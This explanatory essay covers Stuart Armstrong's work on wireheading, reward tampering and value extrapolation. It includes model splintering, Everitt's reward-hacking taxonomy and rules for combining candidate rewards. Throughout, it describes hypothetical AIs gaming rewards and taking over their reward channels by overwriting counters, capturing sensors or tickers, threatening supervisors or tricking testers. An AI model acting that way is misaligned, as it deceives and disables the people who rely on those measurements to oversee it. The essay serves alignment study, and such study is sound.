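# Stuart Armstrong's "Value extrapolation vs Wireheading" and the problem of reward tampering

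## What the post claims and what counts as wireheading

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher, posted "Value extrapolation vs Wireheading" in 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to get AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The post consists of two sentences and a video of a talk that Armstrong gave with Rebecca Gorman at that year's Asilomar conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. In the second sentence, Armstrong announces an example of wireheading, which he describes as "an AI taking over its own reward channel", and a demonstration that value extrapolation can combat it.

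Armstrong goes no further than that in the post, and the argument behind it is spread across his other posts and interviews. Developers train many AI systems using a number that represents how well the system is doing. A capable system may find that it can raise the number by taking control of whatever produces it, without doing the job. Armstrong regards this as a mistake about what the number represented. Training didn't correct the mistake because doing the job and getting the number went together during training. He calls the missing skill value extrapolation, which means sensibly carrying a goal, preference or reward function from a setting where it made sense to one where its terms no longer quite fit.

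The name "value extrapolation" is easily confused with "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's older proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were smarter, knew more and had more self-control. Armstrong distinguished the two in the discussion under *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022). Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates the person and derives values from that idealised person, while value extrapolation works on the concepts in a model of the world and can start without any knowledge of human psychology.

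Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Gorman co-founded Aligned AI, a benefit corporation in Oxford. It launched in February 2022 to reduce existential risk from AI through value extrapolation, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Aligned AI*. The company's ambitions went well beyond wireheading. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session in March 2022, Armstrong called solving value extrapolation "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

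### Reward and its measurement

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a program that takes actions) receives a reward, a single number, as it moves from one state of its environment to the next. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour produces the largest total reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there, so the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks.

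But a program has to compute that number from a sensor's report of where the diamonds are, and the agent learns from the program's output. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, or reward signal, which the agent actually receives. In a second version of the grid, the agent and the reward program see only four tiles at a time, and the agent can step on a special square that adds a fake diamond to the view. The agent receives the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

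Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that under certain assumptions an agent prefers tampering with its reward signal to honest work, however patient or impatient it is. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, and that a factor γ, smaller than 1, shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay. Suppose also that one action, available in every state, sets the signal to 1, while honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1. An agent that tampers at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering therefore earns at least 1 − r more, whatever the value of γ.

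The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Few systems can tamper with their reward in every state, and an agent has to discover the tampering action before training can reinforce it. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a paper on agents with capped rewards, most of the literature treats exploiting the reward channel as optimal under the reward in use and studies whether agents find the exploit. Experiments are needed to establish what trained systems do in practice.

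The word "wireheading" comes from outside AI. In the early 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let the animals switch on the current themselves. The rats did so compulsively and, according to Everitt and colleagues, even forgot to eat and sleep. In Larry Niven's science fiction of around 1970, a "wirehead" is a person addicted to such an implant. AI researchers use the term for a system that triggers its reward directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage, without implying that the system feels pleasure.

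### An AI that raises the air pressure

In 2019 Armstrong tried to define wireheading using an imaginary AI that controls the weather. Its task is to increase air pressure, and it gets a reward for doing so.

The AI could overwrite the internal counter that holds its reward, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what goes down the wire. Armstrong counts all of these as clear wireheading. The AI could also seize every barometer and set it to show high pressure. Or it could leave the barometers alone, build a small dome around each one and pump in air. Armstrong still calls this clearly wireheading, even though every barometer gives a true reading of the air around it.

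Suppose the AI fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which really does raise the pressure. This is an alignment failure, because nobody who asked for higher pressure to get better weather wanted this. But the AI has not faked anything, and Armstrong does not regard it as a central case of wireheading.

No particular dome size separates wireheading from doing the task. If the little domes grow until they merge, a single dome eventually encloses the planet with extra air beneath it, which is a fairly literal way of doing the task and no longer wireheading.

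Armstrong says an AI wireheads when it takes control of the system that measures some property of the world, instead of changing the property as people want. The measuring system must also be much smaller than the thing it measures. The counter, the wire, the supervisors' statements, the barometers and the few cubic metres of air around each barometer are tiny beside the atmosphere, but in the carbon dioxide example the AI acts on the same scale as its goal. Armstrong preferred this definition to others, including some of his own, that fix in advance which variable counts as the measurement. Those are correct for the set-ups they describe, but they miss cases that people would recognise at once as wireheading.

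What counts as narrow depends on the environment. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly to collect points instead of racing. Armstrong thought this was probably not wireheading, because hitting targets is much of what there is to do in that small world. He would have been more inclined to call it wireheading if the agent had found a similar trick in the city-building game SimCity, where the score represents population, tax revenue and much else.

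What counts as wireheading also depends on what people want. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines a human tester who is supposed to press a button if an AI seems to be behaving well. The button alone determines the AI's reward, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. That looks like wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector who will leave after pressing the button, as the developers want, then the same software doing the same thing is doing its job efficiently. Armstrong concluded that wireheading exists only relative to some goal and is not a natural category.

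### Goodhart's law, gaming and tampering

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. On Armstrong's account, every case of wireheading is an instance of this law, because the AI maximises a stand-in for the goal. But not every instance of the law is wireheading. The carbon dioxide example isn't, and neither is a school that teaches to the test. Drilling may narrow the pupils' education, but it is a normal part of teaching, and the school has not taken control of the marking.

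Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, had by then largely stopped using the word "wireheading", and he answered Armstrong's definition with a classification. His umbrella term is reward hacking, in which the reward that the agent observes diverges from how well it is doing the task. He calls it reward gaming (other writers say "specification gaming") if the agent exploits a flaw in the existing reward process, and reward tampering if the agent changes the process. He further divides tampering by what the agent tampers with, which may be the reward function, the observations that feed it, or the preferences of a user who gives feedback.

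In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* lets a player execute arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to write its own score, which would be tampering with the reward function. In another example, a self-driving car tampers with the function's input when it discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

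This scheme agrees with Armstrong's on most of the weather cases. Overwriting the counter is tampering with the reward function, and seizing the barometers is tampering with its input. The carbon dioxide case is gaming, because the instruments work as designed and the AI exploits an objective that left out the composition of the air. The domes are again harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as a change in how observations relate to the relevant features of the world, "beyond its intended range of variation", but the definition doesn't specify that range, so "intended" is vague in the same way as Armstrong's "narrow".

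Later papers keep roughly this division but use different labels. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for exploiting badly specified objectives, and reserves "wireheading" and "reward tampering" for directly manipulating the reward channel. Africa and Ting instead treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking.

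The definition of wireheading affects which remedies to look for. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls for an architecture in which the agent cannot get control of its reward. One reader of Armstrong's definition doubted that wireheading as a whole could have its own solution, because it doesn't seem clearly separate from the rest of specification gaming. Well-defined parts of it, such as tampering with the reward function, might have one. Armstrong's approach is closer to this reader's view. He thinks the AI has extended its goal badly, and he does not propose securing the reward channel. If he is right, whatever fixes the barometer case should also help with the carbon dioxide case.

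### The signal as information

Armstrong gave his most compact diagnosis in August 2026, in the first of two posts on what he now calls value generalisation. (The second, Armstrong's *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), is dated 31 August.) He wrote that wireheading is a mixture of Goodhart's law and a failure of symbol grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing it represents. The AI mistook the reward signal, which was only information about the reward, for the reward itself. Then the environment changed, and the AI became able to control the signal.

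The first half of this, confusing the reading with the pressure, can stay hidden for a long time. As long as the weather AI cannot touch a barometer, the confusion does no harm and nobody can detect it from the AI's behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make the same point about evidence. When people send an agent a large reward to show that something pleased them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that". Armstrong put it more bluntly in a September 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, saying that the wireheaded reading is always the best explanation of the training data because it fits perfectly. A hypothesis about real air pressure fits less well because it has to allow for the occasional faulty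 barometer. If so, collecting more data of the same kind will not remove the problem.

Earlier work also treated reward as information. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an agent that uses the reward signal to learn a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and chooses actions that don't alter its own beliefs about the reward mechanism. The designers still had to write down the possible utility functions by hand. A commenter under *Clarifying wireheading terminology* suggested a simpler approach, in which the AI judges plans by its current value model, so a plan to interfere with the future signal gets no credit for the inflated reward. This removes one motive for tampering, but the current value model has to be right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own paper, whose designs prevent tampering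 from being a useful means to reward but leave open how to specify a good reward. Value extrapolation is aimed at that problem.

### Can a definition do without values?

If wireheading exists only relative to a goal, developers may not be able to rule it out without first specifying that goal. In January 2019 Armstrong leaned towards thinking they cannot. He had come to suspect that work on value learning, low-impact AI and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's readiness to accept correction) needs at least a partial specification of human values.

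By the AXRP interview, Armstrong was more hopeful. He wanted a formula, which he called a syntactic definition, that picks out wireheading "in a way that does not require looking into values much". It would use a difference in size, since capturing the measurement affects a simple part of the universe, while the real reward function concerns a much larger part. He gave about 40% odds that some formula defines wireheading clearly enough for researchers to set it aside. If he found one, he would add it to the definition of value extrapolation. He acknowledged that adding it would itself be a value judgement, because the reason to add it is that people do not want wireheading.

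The government inspector example suggests what information the formula would need. A formula that looks only at the AI's behaviour must return the same verdict in both versions of the story, so it will be wrong in one of them. At a minimum, it also needs information about how much of the world the intended goal covers, whether that is the AI's conduct in general or only one person pressing one button. This is still far less than a full account of human values. The merging domes seem a smaller obstacle, because a formula that classified the small domes as wireheading and returned no verdict on the medium-sized ones would still be well worth having.

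In a 2026 reply under *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong wrote that standard failures such as wireheading and Goodharting are "themselves describable", and that the requirements for proper value generalisation will therefore include avoiding them. This is weaker than what he hoped for in 2022. People can describe wireheading with a story about barometers, and an AI that generalised as well as people do could presumably act on that description. But such an AI would already have the skill that the description was meant to help produce. Without a formula, an AI can recognise a captured measurement only if it has some idea of what the measurement was for and can retain that idea when the world no longer looks as it did in training.

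## How a reward stops being well defined when the world-model changes

Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and it always came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day, and doctors moved to a definition based on the brain. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, describes a hypothetical police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests heart-transplant surgeons. It argues that every human concept outside mathematics is a label for a bundle of features that usually go together, and that the label stops working when the features separate.

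Armstrong named this problem "model splintering" in 2020. It begins when someone has a good idea about what an AI should do and states it in terms of an imperfect model of the world. The AI or the person then switches to another imperfect model, in which the idea is wrong or no longer determines what the AI should do.

Armstrong wanted to study the change from one world-model to another. Theorists of ideal agents often start from a perfect model and ask how closely a practical system approximates it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be producing its observations, easily handles the change from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability from some programs to others. But it shifts probability after every observation, so nothing in the algorithm marks the moment when a goal stated in classical terms may have lost its meaning. People often notice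 such moments. They start with moral rules of thumb and work out how to extend them when their categories no longer fit, even without a complete moral theory.

In March 2022 Armstrong and Gorman distinguished four ideas that they had been conflating. Model splintering is the breakdown of features or concepts when an agent moves from one world-model to another. Value splintering is model splintering that leaves a reward function, goal or preference no longer well defined. Concept extrapolation means carrying a concept over to the new world-model, and value extrapolation means doing this with a value. The narrower terms matter because most concepts can splinter harmlessly. Armstrong told the AXRP podcast that an AI need not extrapolate every concept, only those that people's values closely depend on.

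### Models, refinements and refactored rewards

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. E is the set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values the model is supposed to cover. Q is a probability distribution over those environments, so someone who knows some features can use it to predict others. For an ideal gas, E would be ordinary temperatures and pressures, and Q would express the ideal gas law.

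A refinement of M is a second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, that covers at least the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. For example, Van der Waals's equation refines the ideal gas law by adding a feature, the volume that a mole of the gas's molecules takes up, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen that were the same in the old model are different in the new one.

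A function q maps the new model back to the old one, in this case by dropping the extra feature. It applies only to the part of E* that the old model also covered, which Armstrong calls E*₀. Every environment in the old model must have at least one counterpart in E*₀.

Now take a reward R defined on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new model that satisfies

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every environment e* in E*₀.

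Under this equation, the new reward equals the old one wherever the old model applied. The equation doesn't constrain the new reward outside E*₀, so a reward can have a vast number of refactorings that agree on familiar situations and differ greatly elsewhere. Armstrong narrows these to "natural" refactorings, which are simple to state in terms of the new features and match the old reward at least approximately. The refinement splinters the reward if several natural refactorings exist and disagree.

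### Red cubes and blue eggs

Armstrong illustrates this with objects borrowed from Yudkowsky. A "rube" is a smooth red cube that does not glow in the dark and contains palladium. A "blegg" is a furred blue egg that glows and contains vanadium.

Suppose the first model has only colour and texture, and the reward is the number of red objects. A refined model adds shape and glow. The AI could now count red objects, smooth objects, cubes or dark objects and get the same total each time. It could also use any mixture of the four counts whose weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's mixtures gives 1 point for being a cube, ½ for being smooth and ½ for being dark, and subtracts 1 for being red. A rube still scores 1 and a blegg still scores 0, even though the mixture penalises redness, which the original reward counted. Even an AI that can see only whether an object is red will get the right score,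 because Q lets it infer that a red object is also a smooth, dark cube.

None of this splinters the reward. The refined model can describe a blue cube but gives it a probability of zero, and the refactorings agree on everything that can occur.

A room contains three ordinary rubes and one odd object, a furred red cube. Counting red objects gives a reward of 4, counting smooth objects gives 3, and an equal mixture of the two gives 3.5. The old model had no environment containing a red furred object, so the refactoring equation does not determine which reward to use. In Armstrong's version, the odd object sits among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. An exact test would still classify the reward as splintered, which is one reason he preferred to speak of degrees of splintering.

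The order in which a model grows also matters. Suppose colour and shape always match in training, and the AI's first model includes only colour. If the AI moves to a wider world with that model, "count red objects" carries over unambiguously, and remains unambiguous if the AI later learns about shape. But if the AI goes directly from the training environment to a model with both features, "count red objects" and "count cubes" are equally good ways to extend the reward. Armstrong concluded that an AI should compare each new model with its model of the training environment, rather than with the last version of the reward it used.

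### Wireheading as a splintered reward

In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong's follow-up to the 2020 post, an AI deals with people who then click on a survey to report that they were happy or disappointed. The AI later learns to recognise smiles and finds that they almost always coincide with happy clicks. It can no longer tell which one the reward refers to, but this makes no practical difference, because more of one means more of the other. The reward splinters when the AI meets people who smile and leave before the survey, or bored people who click at random.

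A click is a measurement of happiness, so this case is already close to wireheading. Armstrong had made the connection explicit in 2020 with the rubes and bleggs. In his example, the sorting AI has a detector for each of five features, so its full model has ten features, five for the objects and five for what the detectors report. The reports are correct throughout training, so "sort the real rubes" and "get the detectors to report rubes" earn identical rewards, and the AI may well learn the second. When its model grows to include situations in which the reports are wrong, the two rewards diverge. The definition that covers the furred rube also covers this case, and an AI that applies it can flag possible wireheading. In his slides *"Generalised" models* (2021), Armstrong summarises this by saying that the equation of the reward channel with the desired behaviour splinters.

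In Armstrong and Gorman's 2022 example, an AI's reward is the negative of the carbon dioxide concentration measured by detectors spread over the Earth's surface. The figures below are illustrative and in parts per million.

| | Concentration | Detector reading | Reward based on concentration | Reward based on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 420 | 420 | −420 | −420 |
| After the AI captures the detectors | 450 | 0 | −450 | 0 |

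During training, the two rewards are equal and both satisfy the refactoring equation. After the capture, the reward based on concentration has fallen by 30, while the reward based on the reading has reached its maximum. Armstrong and Gorman point out that people can describe the break as a failure of the concept of "measured CO2", of the link between the gas and the reward, or of the link between the reward and its signal. They regard these as descriptions of the same event, the separation of features that used to go together.

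The AI can notice the problem only if its model has a feature for the concentration as well as one for the reading. An AI that represents only readings is like the one that knew only colour. Its reward carries over smoothly from one model to the next, and learning about the atmosphere later will not change that unless the AI goes back to its training environment and considers what else the reward could have meant.

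The model must also give some probability to situations in which the concentration and the reading differ, preferably before the AI brings one about, as it would by capturing the detectors. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats correlations that the AI's own policy breaks as a further form of splintering, one that may call for extra caution. For example, an AI that enforces the law may find that it has become powerful enough to change the law. According to *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace*, definitions become less useful as an AI gains power, because the AI can bring about more things that were previously only possibilities. But splintering is a property of the model, so an AI that only considers capturing the detectors can find that its reward is ambiguous while the detectors are still intact.

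Faulty instruments create another difficulty. As with the barometers, if a single detector jams during training, the reward based on the reading fits the data better than the reward based on concentration. If refactorings had to match perfectly, the AI would discard the reward that people intended and, with only one candidate left, would detect no splintering. Armstrong allows approximate matches, which keeps the intended reward among the candidates.

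### What counts as simple

That allowance is also one of the weakest points of the definition. Armstrong himself remarked on the definition's "caveats and weaselly terms", which include two uses of "simply" and two judgements about whether rewards are nearly equal.

Armstrong requires simplicity because many strange rewards would otherwise qualify. Suppose the extra object in the room is an ordinary rube. A reward that counts every red object except that one still satisfies the refactoring equation, because the old model did not cover the new object. Without the simplicity requirement, one more rube or a few more seconds of running time would splinter every reward. Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" raises the same problem. It applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things otherwise, so all the evidence collected before that date supports "emeralds are grue" and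 "emeralds are green" equally well.

Nothing in F, E or Q excludes such rewards, so somebody has to exclude them. What counts as simple depends on the features available. Armstrong pointed out that a model that records temperature may give a different answer from one that records deviation from normal temperature. In the AXRP interview, he proposed ignoring grue-like cases unless there was evidence for them, as scientists do. He did not want to rely too much on complexity penalties, and suggested writing the exclusion by hand or deriving it from people's preferences about what their preferences should be like. This is a reasonable reply, since science has managed with the same gap in its foundations. But it makes the definition of splintering depend on human judgement about which differences matter, before anybody has tried to repair a splintered reward.

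One commenter on the 2020 post described a case where the contrived reward is the right one. A factory manager keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors and wants the sorting machine to leave them alone, so "all rubes except that one" is what the manager wants sorted. The exception is easy to state, and therefore natural, if the machine has a feature for being on display. Otherwise, the formula will favour the wrong answer.

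*Reward splintering for AI design* replaces some of the vague terms with quantities. A candidate reward fits better if it is closer to the rewards in the training data and simpler to express. A second quantity measures how much the candidates conflict, by comparing what the AI could achieve by pursuing each one separately with what it could achieve by pursuing a weighted mixture of them. If this second quantity exceeds a threshold, the AI concludes that its reward has splintered significantly.

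Suppose the carbon dioxide AI can either cut emissions, which brings both the concentration and the reading to 400, or capture the detectors, with the result in the table. The best available scores are −400 for concentration and 0 for the reading, an average of −200. Neither plan achieves both. Capturing the detectors averages −225 and cutting emissions averages −400, so the conflict is the difference between −200 and −225, or 25. But if the AI could do both at once, it would achieve the best score on each reward, the conflict would be zero, and the tampering would not trip the threshold. The measure therefore detects tampering only when it competes with the task.

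### Shifted data and fixed sensors

Another commenter objected that Armstrong had conflated two different events. Suppose developers train a classifier to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, and it learns to go by colour. If somebody then shows it a white cat, the classifier is out of distribution, but it has not refined its model. Its features are still pixels, and its model already covered every possible picture. The commenter suggested reserving "splintering" for changes that a learning system makes to itself.

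Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one problem might work for the other. The commenter answered that developers can prevent the first by improving the environment and the second by improving the learning system. The commenter agreed that the options may be much the same once the problem has occurred. Armstrong later told AXRP that all these cases lie on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a revolution in physics.

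The formalism can accommodate the white cat if the first model covers only the training pictures and the second covers all pictures. But the classifier has no such pair of models, so a person or another part of the system has to record what training was like and make the comparison. This matters in practice for wireheading because an ordinary trained system may have no record of when its readings matched the world.

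The same commenter also proposed preventing splintering by defining the reward only in terms of features that directly represent physical sensor readings or commands to physical actuators, and keeping those features in every later model. The reward would then never become ambiguous. In the carbon dioxide example, however, this means choosing the last column of the table. The detector reading is still well defined after the AI captures the detectors, and the reward based on it rises to 0. The proposal therefore removes the ambiguity by choosing a reward that favours wireheading, which is the wrong reward even though it is well defined in every model the AI will use.

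### Whether splintering is a new idea

A reader of the four definitions asked what they added to "underspecification", the machine-learning term for a training process that could return many different predictors with similar accuracy on the data. The ideas overlap a lot. For example, Franklin and colleagues mention a medical classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was detecting the chest drains used to treat them. Researchers could equally well call that underspecification or splintering.

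Armstrong's account adds that an AI can detect, after training, that it is out of distribution on a feature that neither it nor its trainers had noticed. Suppose the sorting AI learns only after training that objects contain metals. It can work out that palladium always went with rubes in training, and then find that palladium often doesn't go with rubes in the wider world.

The account also allows for questions that have no correct answer yet. More X-rays would settle what the lung classifier should detect. But "honour" has split into reputation, reciprocity, chastity and personal integrity, among other things, and Armstrong expects "happiness" to splinter too. No further data would establish whether a being without a continuous identity could be happy, so people would have to choose. Wireheading, at least in the carbon dioxide example, is more like the X-ray case, because people who ask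 for less carbon dioxide know that they do not mean a reading of zero. In that example, splintering is mostly ordinary underspecification, except that the AI itself can create the situation in which the predictors disagree.

The mathematics has not yet produced much. Armstrong recast his models as a category, a structure made up of objects and the transformations between them. According to his 2021 slides, features do not fit well into the category and improvements to Q do not fit at all. As a result, the transitions between models, which were its main purpose, are not easy to understand. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), by a category theorist, concludes that nobody can derive much from the category until someone settles which transformations belong in it. Its author was confident that a sensible class of transformations exists and equally certain that nobody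 had identified it. Armstrong told AXRP that he did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool. It is so general that he could easily build toy worlds in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails, so he regarded the question as mainly experimental.

The wider claim is similarly general. The slides recast ten topics in AI safety as splintering, the last of them "the whole friendly AI problem". Armstrong wrote in 2020 that he could connect almost every recent AI safety post he had read to the idea, but that this was not necessarily a good sign, because "cure-alls cure nothing". The warning seems right for the list as a whole, since a description that fits every failure does not help predict a particular one. The account of wireheading is more specific. Researchers can look for whether a trained system represents the quantity people care about separately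 from its measurement, and whether it has some expectation that the two can differ.

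## Extending the value: producing candidate rewards and choosing among them

In an online exchange about human values, Armstrong described an AI that runs a company and receives the number on a stock ticker as its reward. While the AI is weak, it can raise the number only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the ticker. Armstrong called this takeover a "perfectly correct extrapolation" of the AI's reward function. The function has not changed, but the AI can now raise the number without making the company more valuable.

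The remark raises a difficulty for using value extrapolation as a remedy for wireheading. If seizing the ticker is the correct way to extend the reward function, then extending the reward function seems to cause wireheading. The proposal therefore needs to specify what the AI should extrapolate.

Armstrong's other statements suggest that an AI should extrapolate whatever the reward was evidence of. He told AXRP that an AI whose model has splintered should generate several candidate extrapolations of its "reward information". On this view, training supplies examples of outcomes that people liked, and the AI has to find a rule behind them. "Raise the ticker" and "raise the company's value" both fit the examples, so seizing the ticker is correct only if the AI has already settled on the first rule.

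This makes the standard of a good extrapolation human judgement, which can be unsettled. In the same exchange, Armstrong compared the ticker to contraception. People used to want having children and enjoying sex together, and contraception let them keep the enjoyment without the children. Most people now think this preserved what mattered, but some strongly disagree, and Armstrong expects that people surveyed before contraception would have given very mixed answers. The other participant denied that any wireheading was involved. Armstrong suspects that people decide afterwards which of their old values were the "true" ones. He also told AXRP that human value has no true essence for an AI to recover. People construct a good extrapolation, as they did when they extended "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The ticker is an easier case, because nobody who chose it as a reward wanted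 a captured ticker.

### Two readings of the same videos

The argument that value extrapolation can combat wireheading has four steps:

1. During training, the rewards fit both the intended value and the signal.
2. As the AI becomes more powerful, it can obtain either one without the other.
3. An AI that notices this can list both as candidate rewards.
4. It can then choose between them or pursue some combination.

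Armstrong's simplest illustration, from January 2022, is an AI that developers train on videos of happy humans. They may want it to make more humans happy, which Armstrong calls R1, or to make more videos of happy humans, which he calls R2. He admits that a real definition of "happy" would take far more than this.

Because no observation can rule out the possibility that the reward is the signal itself, Cohen and colleagues conclude that an advanced agent has an incentive to interfere with its own reward. Armstrong accepts the ambiguity but does not think it must lead to wireheading, because the AI can still keep R1 on its list of candidate rewards.

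That helps only if R1 is easy to find, and Armstrong conjectures that it is. The videos fit R2 perfectly, but an AI with a decent model of the world also knows that there are people, that they are sometimes happy, and that their happiness is associated with certain reactions and hormones. Fitting the data to real happiness is much easier than fitting it to stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. R1 therefore ranks below R2 but far above an arbitrary hypothesis, and if developers could rule out R2, the wireheaded reading, the next best candidate would be roughly what they wanted. Armstrong said he strongly believed this but had not proven it.

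One reader of the January post objected that a realistic world-model contains exponentially many hypotheses, so the weight on happy humans would be exponentially small. Another replied that the happy-humans hypothesis also has exponentially many variants, and that their combined weight is what matters. The first reader answered that this holds only if the model's extra dimensions are irrelevant to happiness, and that even irrelevant ones spread the training data more thinly. Someone also suggested building in a preference for hypotheses in which other agents' states of mind explain the rewards. This would move R1 up the list, but only because the designers had built in a preference that favours it.

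Armstrong has a partial answer to the problem of having too many possible rewards. An AI needs candidates only for the features that vary separately in its world-model, which is a much shorter list than every conceivable reward. Suppose the training pictures show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two possible rules, "go by the top digit" and "go by the bottom digit", although a rule based on any curve of either digit would fit just as well. If the AI then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, and it needs a candidate for each. Pictures with half a digit swapped would require other candidates.

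### Pursuing both candidates

Once the AI has R1 and R2 as candidate rewards, it may not have to choose between them. In January 2022, Armstrong proposed applying diminishing returns to every candidate, so that each extra unit of something counts for less than the one before. The AI might still fill the universe with videos, but it would also act to make people happy.

What the AI does depends heavily on the rule. For illustration, an AI has 100 units of resources and can turn each unit into either 1 of R1 or 10 of R2.

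| What the AI maximises | Units spent on people | Units spent on videos |
|---|---|---|
| R1 + R2 | 0 | 100 |
| The smaller of R1 and R2 | about 91 | about 9 |
| log R1 + log R2 | 50 | 50 |
| The same logs, with 1% of the weight on R1 | 1 | 99 |
| log R2 alone, because R1 is missing | 0 | 100 |

With a plain sum, moving a unit from videos to people loses 10 and gains 1, so the best split gives people nothing. Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) recommends rescaling the candidates so that none dominates merely because it is easy to achieve. Dividing each candidate by its highest possible score gives every split of the 100 units the same total. But any extra weight on R2, which fits the data better, then sends all the units to videos again.

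Using the logarithms of the rewards changes this. The log of 10 times a number is the log of the number plus a constant, so it no longer matters that videos take fewer resources to make. Spending nothing on people would make log R1 minus infinity, so they always get something. If R1 has weight w, they get a fraction w of the resources. Armstrong's conjecture about ranking therefore matters a great deal, because people get nearly half the resources if R1 is nearly as plausible as R2, but an exponentially small share if R1's weight is exponentially small.

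Armstrong uses diminishing returns because human values seem to have them. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. Nobody can say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most of the answers people might give lead to a world that still has both art and people. A reader of the 2019 post pointed out that the rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that candidates whose returns diminish slowly could dominate the rest. Armstrong replied that rescaling would deal with those candidates.

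*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* makes a more general objection. Each candidate describes what people want imperfectly, and so does a weighted mixture of them. The weights set the rate at which the AI trades one candidate against another, but they don't reserve a share of the resources for each. The AI could therefore sacrifice the true goal entirely if doing so satisfied enough of the other candidates, unless the true goal had more than half the weight. Armstrong replied that this is right only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. He argued that if losing a key ingredient causes steep losses, the mixture will protect that ingredient. The table supports him for two candidates that compete for the same resources, because the logs turn each candidate's weight into a share. The critic agreed that extra information of this kind helps, but was not sure it could eliminate the problem.

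The rule in the table's second row, maximising the smaller of the two rewards, is the strictest form of what Armstrong calls being conservative across candidates. It produces a good outcome for people here, but the result depends on the units. If the developers counted happiness in tenths, the rule would split the resources equally. Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) argues against using a minimum because a minimum ignores what people know about trade-offs. If one candidate reward is already very low, the AI will give up any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of improving it. He argues that any good reason for caution can be included in the weighted mixture instead.

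None of these rules stops the AI from tampering. In Aligned AI's question session, Armstrong said the aim was for the AI to pursue both goals "rather than merely the latter". An AI that combined the two readings of the stock ticker would seize the ticker, which is easy, and then spend most of its effort running the company. This is far better than neglecting the company, but the AI has still wireheaded, and anyone who relied on the ticker to check its work can no longer do so.

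### When the right candidate is missing

In the last row of the table, people get nothing because R1 was not among the AI's candidates, and diminishing returns cannot help a reward that the AI has not considered. Armstrong told AXRP that getting the right extrapolation as a candidate may be harder than choosing it, and that an AI unsure whether to value videos of happy people or actual happy people has already solved most of the problem. Most machine-learning methods produce only one candidate. Methods that train several models produce a few more, and Bayesian methods produce a huge number, but only because someone has specified the possibilities in advance.

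The same gap can appear in the features the AI uses to build its candidate rewards. If its goals include only world GDP and human survival, no formula combining the two will make human happiness one of its goals. Armstrong gave this as his reason for working on model splintering. He wanted an AI that adds variables as it learns more.

In the Aligned AI session, a questioner imagined people who train an AI only in rooms that contain a chessboard, telling it which rooms are better, and then let it outside, believing they have covered everything that matters morally. Armstrong replied that an AI will behave much more cautiously if it knows how fragile value is, meaning how much can go wrong if one part is left out. The questioner then asked whether the AI would maximise the values it knows and risk harming the others, or wait, perhaps for ever. The questioner also asked whether the approach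 assumed that the AI could list every value people might care about. Armstrong did not answer. Caution is sensible when an AI suspects that its list of values is incomplete, but it does not supply the missing values, and an AI that waits until the list is complete may never act.

### Candidates with opposite signs

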